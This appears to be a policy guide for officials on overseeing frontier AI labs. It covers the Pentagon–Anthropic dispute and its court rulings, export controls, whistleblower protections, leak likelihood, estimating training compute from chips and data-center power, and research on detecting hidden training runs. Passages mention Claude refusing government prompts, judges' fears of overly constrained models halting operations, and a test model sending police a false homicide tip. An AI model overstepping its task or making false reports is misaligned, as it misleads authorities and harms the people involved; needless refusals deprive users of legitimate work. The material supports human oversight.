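A customer can also misread its own experience, so an official who hears that a model refused a request should first check which model it was. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the ordinary commercial model rather than Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem. The government's lawyers later cited the episode repeatedly against Anthropic, although the court found no evidence that the CDC thought anyone had introduced the limits maliciously.

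A standard clause in defense contracts also requires the contractor to report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it if the incident affects protected defense information. The Pentagon sometimes buys AI through more flexible agreements that may leave this clause out, so an official has to read the agreement to know whether the duty applies.

### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

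In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on how the military could use Claude and to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. From December to early March, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei exchanged emails and draft terms with Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael.

The emails gave the Pentagon Anthropic's private opinion of Claude, which the Pentagon's own tests could not provide. Amodei wrote that Anthropic did not consider Claude safe for either use, based on its training and testing, and that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of how its models fail. Officials got this explanation because the two sides were arguing over a clause, and a customer that accepted the standard terms might never have heard it.

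The government then ended the relationship over the same dispute. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company.

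Much of the government lost its first-hand experience of a leading model because of a dispute over two contract terms. Agencies that had no part in the dispute lost access within days. The Treasury removed Claude from its systems, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended it, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, paused work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. Its scientists are among the few people who can judge whether a model contains dangerous information about those weapons.

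The dispute also showed that a customer can badly misunderstand its supplier. On March 2, after parts of the government had been using Claude for about two years, Michael wrote a four-page memo to justify the label. He warned of possible "backdoors" and argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation. The government backed away from this argument in court, and Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no such access. The official record contains no discussion of the Pentagon's own tests of each model. The people who ran those tests may well have known how Claude was installed, but the memo does not reflect that knowledge.

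On March 4, a day after Hegseth formally designated the company, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so the case went to two courts. On August 27 Lin struck down the designation made under the first, a law about an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a national security system. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it.

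On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law. This 2018 law covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system in order to deny or disrupt its operation. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, whatever the motive. On this reading, the Pentagon had to consider only what Anthropic does.

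The majority worried mainly about Anthropic's influence over its own models. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorized and necessary. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the judges' examples. Built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested, and the two sides had argued over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations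 to fail.

The majority seems right that a lab has real influence over a customer's model, and this can be consistent with Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot touch a model once it is installed. A lab influences what a model will refuse when it trains the model, and each new Claude completely replaces the old one, so a customer that keeps upgrading depends on the lab's choices even if there is no backdoor. The customer's tests may also miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances.

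But every other lab has the same influence over its models, and the government conceded in Lin's court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Anthropic differed from the other labs because it insisted on restrictions and wrote them down. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant the law for "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She objected that the majority's reading turns a contractor into a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer had argued that a government unhappy with a model can decline to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

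The ruling may make labs less candid with the agencies they supply. A company that explains in an email what its model should not do now creates evidence that could be used to exclude it, which gives it a reason to stay vague. CCIA, a trade group that joined a brief in the case, warns contractors about this uncertainty. The Pentagon can reply that it needs to know about every restriction before an operation begins, and that the threat of exclusion gives suppliers a reason to list them all at the start. The threat may get suppliers to list the restrictions in a contract, which the Pentagon can read anyway, but it is less likely to get a lab to share private doubts about a model.

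On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The administration never fully stopped dealing with the company. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported in May that the administration was defending the blacklisting in court while trying to work out how to adopt Mythos.

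### The threat of export controls

In October 2026 Michael, who now handles relations with the labs for the Super Intelligence Force, agreed with an interviewer that export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports his account of the June action against Anthropic. He said the company refused to pull back a model that the government had found to be jailbroken, and that it was under export controls within two hours. He mentioned Justice Department enforcement as another tool.

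Export controls can hurt a lab that sells nothing abroad, because US law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* says the June order covered "any foreign national", including Anthropic's foreign employees. US citizens could in theory have kept using the two models, but Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) reports that both became unavailable worldwide.

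Permanent export controls would give the government some information, because a company that applies for an export license has to describe the technology, who will receive it and what they will use it for. The threat of a shutdown is a less reliable source, because a lab has much less reason to report a jailbreak that only its own staff know about than one that officials would soon discover anyway.

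Labs already have reason to be guarded with the task force, since one of its leaders chairs the FTC, which is investigating some of the labs. Anthropic has a further reason because Michael, who is setting up the reporting system, called the company a "hostile party" in an official memo in March. The government could reduce this problem by sending incident reports first to technical staff who have no say over contracts or export controls.

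### Who can blow the whistle, and to whom

An employee who tells officials about a lab without permission risks being fired or sued. Several laws reduce the risk, but each covers only certain people and subjects.

| Law | Who it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company |
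| US defense contractor law | Employees of contractors and subcontractors | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, or lawbreaking related to the contract | Members of Congress, inspectors general, contract officials and others |
| EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | Employees, former employees, contractors, job applicants and others | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, national authorities or the AI Office; the public in some cases |
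| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a federal bill) | Employees, former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, serious dangers, or security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology | Regulators, the Justice Department, Congress, or a supervisor |

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing a protected employee for such a report or using a contract to prevent one. A large developer must also set up an anonymous internal channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, and inform its directors every quarter. If a fired employee shows that the report contributed to the firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. From 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymized, combined information about employees' reports every year.

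SB 53 protects a small group of people. It includes a safety researcher who assesses the risk of an accident, but it may not include an engineer who runs the training cluster, and the law does not mention contractors. A general California law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency, but many of the facts that a government would most want to know involve no violation. For example, an engineer who told the attorney general that the company was secretly training a model ten times larger than its last one might have no protection, because no American rule requires the company to announce the run and its size alone does not show a specific danger.

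SB 53's list of recipients also omits Cal OES, which receives the labs' internal-use summaries. An employee who knows that a summary is false should therefore report it to the attorney general.

The defense contractor law helps officials who work with a lab's contracts, because it is attached to Pentagon funding and covers ordinary employees. It is less clear whether the law applies to every flexible agreement the Pentagon uses to buy AI. It does not let anyone give classified information to a person without a clearance.

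The EU's AI Office accepts anonymous reports online. The EU whistleblower directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026, protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true. They may go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or if the public is in imminent danger. But the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, and most employees of the leading labs work in the US. A researcher in San Francisco can send the AI Office a report, but would probably struggle to use a European law to get their job back if they were fired for it.

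The federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill several of these gaps. It would cover contractors and former employees, and an employee could report a serious danger even if the company had broken no law. It would also prevent employment agreements from waiving these rights. An employee who reported an unannounced training run would still not be protected unless they could point to a danger, a security lapse or a violation.

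Two federal rules can help an official reassure a nervous source. A person is immune from liability under trade secret law for giving trade secrets to a government official in confidence, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A company also may not use a confidentiality agreement to stop anyone from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements did this.

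### The resignations of Coxon and Robinson

Two people left leading labs in fall 2026 and publicly criticized them. Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. He called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

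Both statements deserve some weight because they came from people who had seen the companies from inside and gave up good jobs. But they are judgments, and neither includes a test result, a date or a specific model that an official could ask about. Officials also can't tell from a company's culture whether its next model will be harmful. They learned from the public attention to Coxon's resignation that at least one insider was very worried, which they could have guessed from what lab employees had been saying for years.

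A resignation is more useful to officials as a lead than as evidence. Someone who led the writing of safety reports should know what the drafts contained, who removed a finding, and whether a launch date left time for a test. An investigator could ask Robinson about these things in a private interview. If a confidentiality agreement prevents a former employee from answering voluntarily, a subpoena generally overrides it. The interview should happen soon, because a lab may replace its best internal model within months, and a former employee's knowledge would then be out of date.

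Employees can also speak as a group without resigning. In March 2026, OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Officials can learn from such a brief what some employees believe, but a legal argument is unlikely to reveal an employer's secrets.

### Can a company of thousands keep a secret?

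Some people think governments don't need to worry much about hidden activity, because someone in a company with thousands of employees will always talk. A leak during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a good example. On February 27 Amodei sent staff an angry internal post that called OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon "safety theater". The Information had published it by March 4, and Anthropic apologized for its tone.

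Lin found no sign that officials knew of the post when they designated Anthropic on March 3. The Pentagon apparently learned from a news site what Amodei had told his staff, even though it was in a bitter dispute with the company and had its models on classified networks.

The post was also easy to leak, since it went to employees generally and concerned a public quarrel. Whether other secrets leak depends on how many people know them and how likely each person is to talk. If *n* people know a secret and each has the same independent chance *p* of revealing it in any month, the chance that it stays secret for *m* months is (1 − *p*)^(*nm*). If *p* is one in a thousand, a secret known to 2,000 people has about a 14% chance of staying secret for one month and almost no chance of staying secret for six. A secret known to 50 people has a 74% chance of staying secret for six months.

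Nobody knows *p* for an AI lab. The physicist David Robert Grimes estimated a similar rate for large conspiracies in a 2016 paper, using exposed cases such as the NSA's mass surveillance program. He chose a figure that favored the conspirators, about four in a million per person per year. At that rate, 2,000 people would have a 96% chance of keeping a secret for five years. The leaked post suggests that lab employees talk far more readily than that, at least about office politics.

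Labs can lower both numbers. They lower *n* by giving a project a code name and restricting its files to the people who need them. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. Soviet spies still learned about the bomb well before Vice President Harry Truman did. Similarly, a foreign intelligence service that recruits one engineer at a lab may know more about the lab than the legislature of the lab's own country does.

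Confidentiality terms and stock make employees less likely to disclose what they know. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing stock they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists revealed it. The company had kept these terms out of the press for at least a year, even though some of its unhappiest former employees had seen them. Staff who expect their shares to make them rich also have a reason to keep quiet, even without such a clause.

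Loyalty may matter as much as money. Many employees joined a lab because they thought it was more careful than its rivals, and they may believe that a leak would help a less careful company or a hostile state. They might report a stolen model at once but say nothing about a powerful one their own managers control. The formula also assumes that people decide independently, but a scandal or a mass layoff could suddenly break their loyalty and lead dozens of them to talk in the same week.

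AI agents weaken the claim more than any of these. When agents write the code, run the experiments and summarize the results, a project that once needed 200 people may need 20, and those 20 may read only a tiny part of the work and can't leak the rest. An agent could contact the authorities itself, but officials could hardly rely on such reports. The homicide tip that Anthropic's test model sent to the Philadelphia police, for example, was false.

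Outside a lab, cloud providers, chip suppliers and testing firms each see part of its work, and California law voids most agreements that would stop its employees from joining a competitor. Rival labs may therefore hear about a new model before any official does, and an official could ask them about it. Rivals have reasons to exaggerate, but they can usually tell whether a rumor is technically plausible.

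This evidence suggests that officials can reasonably expect to hear about a lab's major new model within months if hundreds of people are using it. Employees have revealed the existence of unreleased models before. It would be much riskier to assume that someone will also reveal what a small team is doing with the model, which safeguards are turned off, or what the agents did overnight.

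## Estimating training from chips, data centers and power use

A government can estimate, without anyone's cooperation, how much computation a lab could put into a training run. It multiplies the number of chips by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the run uses, and the length of the run. Finding those four numbers is harder than multiplying them. The research group Epoch AI does this publicly for large data centers, and its *Methodology* gives the formulas and known errors. The firm SemiAnalysis sells a similar model to companies but does not publish it, according to FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

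### Counting the chips

The first step is to estimate how many chips exist and who bought them. Analysts can get a rough total by dividing a chipmaker's published revenue by an estimated price per chip. Epoch keeps separate estimates of total sales and of which companies own the chips, and assumes that a chip is in use about three months after its sale. Analysts also have to check what a source counts as a chip, because Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 processors and a misunderstanding can double or halve the estimate.

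The US government has better records of chips that go abroad. A company that wants to ship advanced AI chips to a restricted destination has to apply for a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The application lists the buyer, the final user, and the number, value and intended use of the chips. The State, Defense and Energy Departments help review applications, so officials there may also know about a large order. Export law keeps applications confidential, but the chair or senior minority member of a congressional committee with jurisdiction can ask for them.

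Governments learn little about American labs from export license records, because a chip that goes to a data center in Texas needs no export license. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's best chips, so US customs officers see many of them arrive, usually inside servers. But the tariff codes for servers also cover ordinary computers. Smuggled chips appear in license and customs records only under a false description, if at all.

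### Finding the buildings

Epoch usually learns of a new site from company announcements, news reports or social media, then looks for it in satellite images. For example, after the New York Times reported on Amazon data centers in Mississippi, Epoch searched images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and compared the buildings there with an Amazon site it already knew in Indiana.

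Unlike a warehouse, a large AI data center has rows of cooling units with fans on the roof or beside the building, a line of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that the cooling equipment makes big sites particularly hard to hide, because the chips would overheat without it.

Local permits contain details that images can't show. Diesel backup generators pollute the air, so their owner normally needs an air quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. The application may also include blueprints, the number of buildings planned and the owner's name. Many local governments post these documents online.

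Satellite images can give months of warning that a company is adding computing capacity. Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI began clearing land for its Colossus 2 data center in Memphis, Tennessee, in February 2025, and Epoch thinks the first group of chips was running by October. An analyst who noticed the clearing would have had about eight months' notice, but the images would not have shown what SpaceXAI planned to do with the chips.

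As of December 3, 2026, Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten put the figure at 15%, but they counted chips instead of capacity, which may explain part of the difference. Epoch is most likely to miss sites below about 100 megawatts. Together these sites could hold a lot of computing capacity, and they would matter more to a government looking for a small secret project than they do to Epoch.

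### From fans to megawatts

The next step is to estimate a site's IT power, meaning the electricity its computing equipment can use, without the cooling. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, so the cooling system has to be about as large as the computing load. Epoch fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and uses it to estimate a unit's capacity from its type, its size and the number and width of its fans. It then applies this formula:

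IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each at a Google building in Omaha, and used its model to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to almost exactly the same capacity.

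Most estimates are less precise. Epoch believes 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so if it estimates 500 megawatts, the true value would usually be between about 360 and 700. Some errors are larger. When Epoch mistook one kind of cooler for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, its model gave 1.5 gigawatts for a single building, which was plainly too much. Amazon's standard data center can hold tens of thousands of chips, but it has no visible fans outside, so the cooling model doesn't work on it.

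It helps to check the result against the site's generators, substation and grid connection. Six sources for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, gave estimates of 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Each source can mislead. Backup generators increasingly cover only part of a large site's load, and a permit shows a plan that the company may since have changed. Estimates also change as evidence improves. In November 2026 Epoch cut its power estimate for a Huawei site in China from 184 to 170 megawatts, and its estimate of the number of chips of the main type there from 118,000 to 104,700, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*.

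### A worked example

Colossus 2 is a good site for practicing these estimates because more is known about it than about most sites. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts its IT power at 946 megawatts. It was the largest AI data center in Epoch's list until the Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, passed it with about 1,037 megawatts (Epoch AI, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*).

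The number of chips a site can run is its power divided by the power each chip needs, including the chip's share of the server and network. Nvidia rates a B200 in this kind of server at up to 1.2 kilowatts. Multiplying that by 1.74, Epoch's allowance for the other equipment, gives about 2.1 kilowatts per chip, so 946 megawatts would supply about 453,000 chips. SpaceX's filing for its share sale gives the count more directly. It lists 110,000 chips, then another 110,000, then at least 220,000 more, or about 440,000 in total. Dividing 946 megawatts by that total gives 2.15 kilowatts per chip.

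Each of these chips can do about 5 × 10^15 operations a second with 8-bit numbers, which Epoch believes most frontier training runs now use. Real runs are slower because chips wait for data and for each other. Suppose the run achieves 40% of the theoretical speed:

1. 440,000 chips × 5 × 10^15 = 2.2 × 10^21 operations a second for the whole site
2. 2.2 × 10^21 × 40% = 8.8 × 10^20 operations a second in use
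3. 10^26 ÷ 8.8 × 10^20 = about 114,000 seconds, or 32 hours, to reach 10^26 operations
4. 8.8 × 10^20 × 90 days (7.8 million seconds) = about 6.8 × 10^27 operations in total

The 40% is the least certain of these numbers. Meta reported between 38% and 43% for Llama 3.1 405B, which it trained with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely with 8-bit numbers, and its published figures imply that it reached only about 17% of the chips' 8-bit speed. A cautious analyst would therefore also try 20%. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the answer.

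| Change | Time to reach 10^26 | Total after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 days | 6.8 × 10^27 |
| 2 kilowatts per chip, so 473,000 chips | 1.2 days | 7.4 × 10^27 |
| 20% use | 2.6 days | 3.4 × 10^27 |
| 16-bit numbers, at half the speed | 2.6 days | 3.4 × 10^27 |
| Older H100 chips, at 1.45 kilowatts each | 2.2 days | 4.0 × 10^27 |
| True power 1.4 times lower | 1.8 days | 4.9 × 10^27 |
| True power 1.4 times higher | 0.9 days | 9.6 × 10^27 |
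| The run gets a third of the site | 3.9 days | 2.3 × 10^27 |

The power error probably matters less at Colossus 2 than elsewhere, since the chip count comes from a securities filing. The filing implies about 830 megawatts for the servers alone. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* checks that figure against the cooling equipment, which could support about 850 megawatts of computing, and the power supply, which could support about 900. Both are a little below the headline figure of 946 megawatts, so the site may not have been able to run everything at once in June.

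At a site without such a filing, several errors can combine. If the power estimate is 1.4 times too high, the chips run at 20% utilization and the training run uses only a third of the site, the 90-day total falls to about 8 × 10^26 operations, a twelfth of the highest figure in the table. The run would still pass 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American state laws, in about 11 days. An outside estimate can therefore show quite reliably that a site is able to cross a legal threshold, but the size of any particular run remains very uncertain.

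### What the chips might be doing

All of these totals are calculated as if the chips were training one model, but a site can also run experiments or serve customers. Epoch estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used most of its 2024 research computing for experiments and much less for the final training runs of the models it released. So even if an analyst knew that a site was used only for research, attributing all its capacity to one model would overestimate the computing used to train that model.

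Outside observers also can't tell from a building whose model is being trained there. SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 2, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users along with SpaceXAI. How the three divide the site isn't public, so any one of them could be using anything from a small fraction to nearly all of its computing power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google DeepMind as that site's user but marks this as "speculative". Labs often rent computing from companies such as Oracle and Amazon under secret terms. A lab can also spread one training run over several sites, in which case an estimate based on a single building would be too low.

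Training compute is also only a rough guide to what a model can do, and some training runs fail outright. An analyst who finds that a lab's computing capacity has tripled in a year has good reason to ask about its next model, but could only guess at what that model will be able to do.

### Can power use separate training from serving?

Training and serving use electricity differently. When thousands of chips train one model, they pause together about once a second to exchange results, and power use falls by roughly 30% during each pause. Serving usually produces no such rhythm because customers' requests arrive at irregular times. The swings during training are large enough to matter to a power grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that when Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, power use across the data center sometimes jumped by tens of megawatts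 at once.

Training is easy to distinguish from other work using measurements taken next to the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. From five-second recordings, they could tell training from both serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on models their classifier had not been trained on. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used readings that chips already report. This is cheaper, but the operator controls those readings. Few governments are likely to get access to either source.

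A meter on the cable into the building is more realistic. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether such a meter could pick out the once-a-second rhythm of a large run among smaller jobs. The rhythm varies because one slow chip or overloaded network link delays all the rest, so they used a sonar method that tracks a signal as its frequency drifts. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of training runs from five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings that had no large run. A meter that checked every five minutes would therefore raise about three false alarms a day at a site with no large run, so an analyst should look at many recordings before drawing a conclusion. Hiding a run from such a meter appears to be possible but expensive.

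The main weakness is that the data were simulated. Real measurements from whole data centers are proprietary, so Kimpson and colleagues had to build their own model of how serving uses power. They also point out that the meter detects a rhythm in power use, not training itself. Servers that process customers' prompts in bulk, or run large batches of test questions, might produce a similar rhythm. Batteries between the meter and the chips, like those at Colossus 2, might smooth it out.

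The method needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Ordinary utility meters are too slow, typically recording a total every 15 minutes or every hour. Some equipment on the high-voltage grid takes 30 or more readings a second, so a grid operator may already have suitable data for a few sites. Operators may also start collecting it for more sites. *Information is Power* (Maksimov, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, issued an alert at its highest level about data centers and urged grid companies to collect detailed information on them. NERC wants to prevent blackouts, but fast measurements would also help with estimating training.

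Power use is also a poor guide to the amount of computation. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the same three researchers measured Nvidia A100 chips and found that the energy per operation varies widely with the kind of arithmetic and the data. In the worst case, even a perfect record of power use could not rule out undeclared work exceeding the machine's full capacity in the declared arithmetic format. If inspectors could also rerun the declared work under known conditions, the undeclared work they could not rule out would fall to about 6% of capacity.

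*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and serving may become harder to tell apart as developers rely more on computation at the time of use. In post-training, for instance, a model often generates huge numbers of answers so that the developer can reward the good ones. Its power use during this step could look much like that of a busy chatbot. A reading of "no training" might therefore rule out only a large pre-training run.

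### What governments collect themselves

Governments already hold some of these numbers or plan to collect them. The records are kept in different places because officials wanted them for different reasons, mostly related to trade or the electricity supply.

| Record | Who holds it | What it contains | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export license applications | US Commerce Department; State, Defense and Energy review them | Buyer, final user, number of chips, purpose | Exports only |
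| Air quality and building permits | State and local governments | Generators, building plans, owner | Quality varies by place |
| Requests to connect to the grid | Utilities and grid operators | Location and peak demand | Plans may change |
| Registry of large power users | The grid operator PJM | Customers of 50 megawatts or more | Covers only PJM's region |
| US data center energy survey (proposed) | Energy Information Administration | Yearly energy use of sites of 1 megawatt or more | Public sees only totals |
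| EU data center reports | European Commission and national governments | Yearly energy use and installed computing power | Public sees only totals |
| Reports on cloud customers (proposed) | US Commerce Department | Large training runs by foreign customers | Not in force |
| Location checks on chips (in a bill) | US Commerce Department | Whether an exported chip is where it should be | Not law |

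**Power filings.** When a data center asks for a grid connection, its operator reports peak demand, the most power it will ever need from that connection. This is close to the figure an analyst needs, and the utility learns it well before the building opens. But Maksimov notes that operators don't have to report how their power use varies or how it is split between training and serving. A site that generates its own electricity may also need much less from the grid than its computers use. Colossus 2, for example, got some of its first power from gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi.

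Regulators are tightening the rules for large electricity users, mostly because of costs and blackouts. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change how they connect users above 50 megawatts, according to the law firm White & Case. PJM, a grid operator covering 13 states, proposed a registry of large users in July, and its plan would also let it cut their power in a shortage (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). FERC has since approved a rule that makes utilities report customers of 50 megawatts or more to the registry, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026).

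In October the Energy Department urged FERC to have PJM track continuously whether each large project opens, shrinks, is delayed or is canceled (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). The department wants to know who should pay for new power plants. An AI official could use the same records to see which labs' plans are on schedule.

**Energy surveys.** The US has no comprehensive measurement of its data centers' energy use. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard et al., 2026) estimates the national total by modeling equipment shipments and power use per device. The Energy Information Administration (EIA) ran voluntary pilots in 2026 and identified 196 companies with data centers in the pilot regions (EIA, 2026). On November 27 it proposed an annual survey of every site of 1 megawatt or more, and it expects about 1,400 responses.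 *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (Voltgrid News, 2026) points out that the notice doesn't list the questions or make clear whether companies have to answer. Comments close on January 26, 2027.

The survey will be of little use for watching a particular lab. It covers the previous year, so a training run could be long over before the figures arrive. The EIA would also collect the answers under a 2018 law on statistical confidentiality, which allows it to use them only for statistics. It could publish national totals but could not tell the Commerce Department how much power one named site used. 商傳媒 reports that a separate bill, which Congress passed on December 1, would add computing sites to Form 861, a form that utilities already fill in. That might be more useful, since the EIA publishes much of what utilities put on the form.

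Under a 2024 EU regulation, operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power must report their energy use, water use and size every year. Their reports do not have to separate training from other work, and only combined figures are made public.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would have given the estimated number of operations in the training run and its expected start and end dates, which analysts using the method above have to guess. The rule would not have covered an American lab that rented computing from an American cloud company. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for its AI provisions.

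**Chip location.** The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to check where exported AI chips are. The check could be an inspection, a statement from the company, or a signal from the chip. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a chip that answers a trusted server within two milliseconds must be within about 300 kilometers of it. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In November the Senate was considering the bill for inclusion in the annual defense act.

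In the version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March, the Commerce Department would choose the method and have up to a year to impose it. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the inspections need only be "periodic", so a company could anticipate them and move chips beforehand. The requirement applies only to chips abroad, so it could help find smuggled chips in China, but the government would learn nothing from it about a data center in Memphis.

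### Who puts the records together

No US agency appears to combine all of this information. The Commerce Department knows about exported chips, PJM about large connections in its region, and a county office in Tennessee or Mississippi about the turbines. Someone with all three sets of records could check them against each other, as Epoch does with public sources, and might notice that a lab had bought far more chips than its known buildings could power. Intelligence agencies may do this for China. It isn't publicly known whether they do it for American companies, and the law restricts what they may collect within the United States.

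Secrecy rules are part of the reason. The statistical law keeps the EIA from sharing its survey answers, export law limits who can see license applications, and utilities treat details of grid connections as sensitive. The EU is in a slightly better position, because the Commission has both the energy reports and the AI Office. But it promised operators that it would keep data on individual sites confidential, and the officials who handle the energy reports work in a different department from the AI Office.

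An official who needs an answer soon would do best to start with Epoch's list and the local permits, which anyone can read. The official can then use confidential records to answer specific questions, such as which company rents a site or when the next substation will be ready.

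## Checking whether a lab's reports are true

Satellite images and power records can show that a lab has more computing capacity than it admits to, but not whether its safety tests went as it described or whether anyone reads the alerts from its monitoring system. To check those claims, officials need access to the company's records, models or staff. Several authorities have legal powers to obtain this access, but they have used few of those powers on a frontier lab.

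| Power | Trigger | Reach inside the lab | Known use on a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: demand documents | The Commission wants to check compliance | Documents and any further information it needs | Since August 24, 2026 |
| EU: evaluate a model | Documents fall short, or officials suspect a systemic risk | The model, possibly with its source code | None |
| California: lawsuit by the attorney general | A false statement, a missing document or a broken framework | Internal records, through subpoenas | No SB 53 penalty |
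| New York: DIGIT's rules and lawsuits by the attorney general | A missing or false filing, from January 2027 | Whatever the rules require; records through subpoenas | Not yet in effect |
| Illinois: outside audit | Every year from 2028 | Depends on the auditor's access | Not yet in effect |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) orders | A study, or suspected deception of consumers | Documents and sworn answers | Several since 2023 |
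| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) subpoenas | Suspected deception of investors | Documents, emails and sworn testimony | A reported inquiry into OpenAI |
| Congressional subpoenas | A committee's inquiry | Documents and testimony | Letters, but no known subpoena |
| Defense Production Act | A presidential order on national defense | Records, premises and sworn testimony | Reports in 2024 |

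### The Commission's powers

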